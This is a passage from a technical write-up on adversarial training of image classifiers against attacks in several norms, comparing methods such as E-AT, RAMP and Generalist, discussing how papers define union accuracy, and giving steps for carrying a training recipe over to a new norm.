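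Neural networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein tested the linear result on one. They fine-tuned it with several pairs of L-infinity and L1 budgets whose product stayed the same, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The L2 robustness curves were similar for all pairs, as the result predicts.

Their main results also show that, at these budgets, the L2 attack almost never succeeds on an image where the L-infinity attack fails. For E-AT, accuracy is 43.0% under L-infinity and 42.4% under all three attacks, so at most 0.6% of the images are classified correctly under L-infinity but misclassified under L2 or L1. For the other multi-norm methods, this share is at most 1.7%.

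A larger L2 budget changes this. Jin and colleagues tested multi-norm methods on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets, both with an L1 budget of 12. One method, *RAMP* (2024), trains a network to give similar class scores under attacks in different norms.

| Method | Union at L-infinity 2/255, L2 0.5 | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 1.5 | Union at L-infinity 8/255, L2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 55.4% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
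| Tramèr and Boneh | 56.4% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 35.6% |
| RAMP | 59.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| RAMP with S2O | 59.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 37.5% |

At L2 1.5, the L2 attack is the hardest for every method, and E-AT is about ten points behind. This is expected from the theorem, because 1.5 is far above 0.614 and E-AT never trains on L2 attacks. Its clean accuracy is also about nine points higher than the others', so some of the gap may come from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. S2O adds 0.8 points of union accuracy to RAMP at the first set of budgets and 0.4 at the second, which could be within the variation between runs.

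### Fine-tuning from one norm to another

E-AT also works as a short fine-tuning stage for a network that is already robust to attacks in one norm. For each batch, it picks L1 or L-infinity with probability proportional to the network's current error under that norm, so the balance shifts as the errors change. If the error is 90% under L1 and 40% under L-infinity, it picks L1 for about 69% of batches.

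Croce and Hein trained the large L-infinity network of Gowal and colleagues this way for three epochs. Its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its L-infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also trains on L-infinity and L1 by sampling one norm for each batch.

For someone who wants to change norms instead of combining them, Croce and Hein also fine-tuned on the new norm alone. These are their results for the two large CIFAR-10 networks:

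| Original training | Fine-tuning | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | None | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| L-infinity | L2, 3 epochs | 92.8% | 47.4% | 80.0% |
| L2 | None | 94.1% | 43.1% | 81.7% |
| L2 | L-infinity, 3 epochs | 92.3% | 58.5% | 73.5% |

Fine-tuning an L-infinity-trained network on L2 brought it within 1.7 points of the network trained on L2 from the start, while fine-tuning in the reverse direction fell 7.1 points short. On ImageNet, however, one epoch of L-infinity fine-tuning raised the robust accuracy of an L2-trained ResNet-50 at 4/255 from 25.0% to 31.5%, compared with 29.8% for a ResNet-50 from the same developers trained on L-infinity throughout. Fine-tuning is therefore a low-compute first test in either direction, but a poor result doesn't prove that full training would fail.

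### Two meanings of union accuracy

Most papers use "union" for the share of images classified correctly under every attack. By this measure, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, compared with 15.21% for MSD. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "union" for the average of two AutoAttack scores, one under L-infinity and one under L2.

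Their method, Generalist, trains a separate network for each norm and regularly averages the networks' parameters. The mixing ratio is again a weight between norms. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18. The last column gives the lower of each network's two scores, which is the highest accuracy it could have under both attacks at once.

| Method | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | Average, called "Union" | Limit under both attacks |
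|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, L-infinity | 44.37% | 56.99% | 50.68% | 44.37% |
| AVG | 39.48% | 61.34% | 50.41% | 39.48% |
| MSD | 46.08% | 58.97% | 52.53% | 46.08% |
| RAMP | 48.32% | 55.57% | 51.95% | 48.32% |
| Generalist, two norms | 46.24% | 65.09% | 55.67% | 46.24% |

Generalist's average is 3.72 points higher than RAMP's, but its accuracy under both attacks at once can't exceed 46.24%, while RAMP's could reach 48.32%. If each network loses about a point to images it classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack but not under the L2 attack, RAMP is about two points ahead. PGD-AT and AVG have almost the same average, but the upper limits on their accuracy under both attacks differ by almost five points.

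On the larger WideResNet-32-10, Generalist scores highest in the comparison under each norm (53.29% and 68.07%), so its lead there is more likely to hold under either definition.

Two other details affect the size of Generalist's lead. The E-AT baseline in *Generalist++* has 34.98% L-infinity and 55.70% L2 accuracy, 8 and 11 points below Croce and Hein's own results with a similar network. On CIFAR-100, the reported "Union" for Generalist with ResNet-18 is 33.84%, but its two scores, 24.23% and 38.25%, average 31.24%. Using that average reduces the lead over MSD from 4.9 points to 2.3.

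Average and worst-case robustness over several norms generally differ widely. *Auto-ART* reports that, across ten RobustBench models, the average is 12.3 points below the L-infinity score and the worst case is 23.5 points below it. A network can score well on average while having almost no protection in one of the norms.

### Moving a recipe to the other norm

1. **Rebuild the attack first.** Change the step and the projection to the new norm, and scale the step size to the new radius. Ten of the original TRADES steps of 0.007 cover at most 0.07 in L2, a seventh of a radius of 0.5, so the attack would be far too weak. Augustin and colleagues used seven steps of 0.1 with momentum.

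2. **Train a PGD-AT baseline in the new norm.** It has no β, so it shows whether the rest of the recipe works. Adjust weight decay, augmentation and training length here, then keep them fixed.

3. **Run the old β and record the size of both loss terms.** If the divergence term is much smaller than it was in the old norm, include more large values in the sweep. If it is larger, include more small ones.

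4. **Sweep β again.** For a recipe that used 6 under L-infinity, 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24 would be a reasonable first set for L2. To save time, fine-tune an existing robust network for three epochs at each value, then train the best two or three in full. The order after three epochs may not match the order after a full run.

5. **Test at more than one budget.** For L2 on CIFAR-10, use 0.5 and 1.0. A choice made only at 0.5 would have missed the crossing in the two TRADES runs. If the network began with L-infinity training, add a minimum-norm L2 attack to AutoAttack.

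6. **If both norms matter, save the result for every image under every attack.** Count the images that survive all of them, and report that figure beside the separate scores. Start from the network trained on the harder norm, and add joint training only if it raises this count. Use E-AT only when the L2 budget is below √(ε₁ε∞).

7. **Publish β for each norm,** with the range of values tried, and say so if it was carried over without a new sweep.
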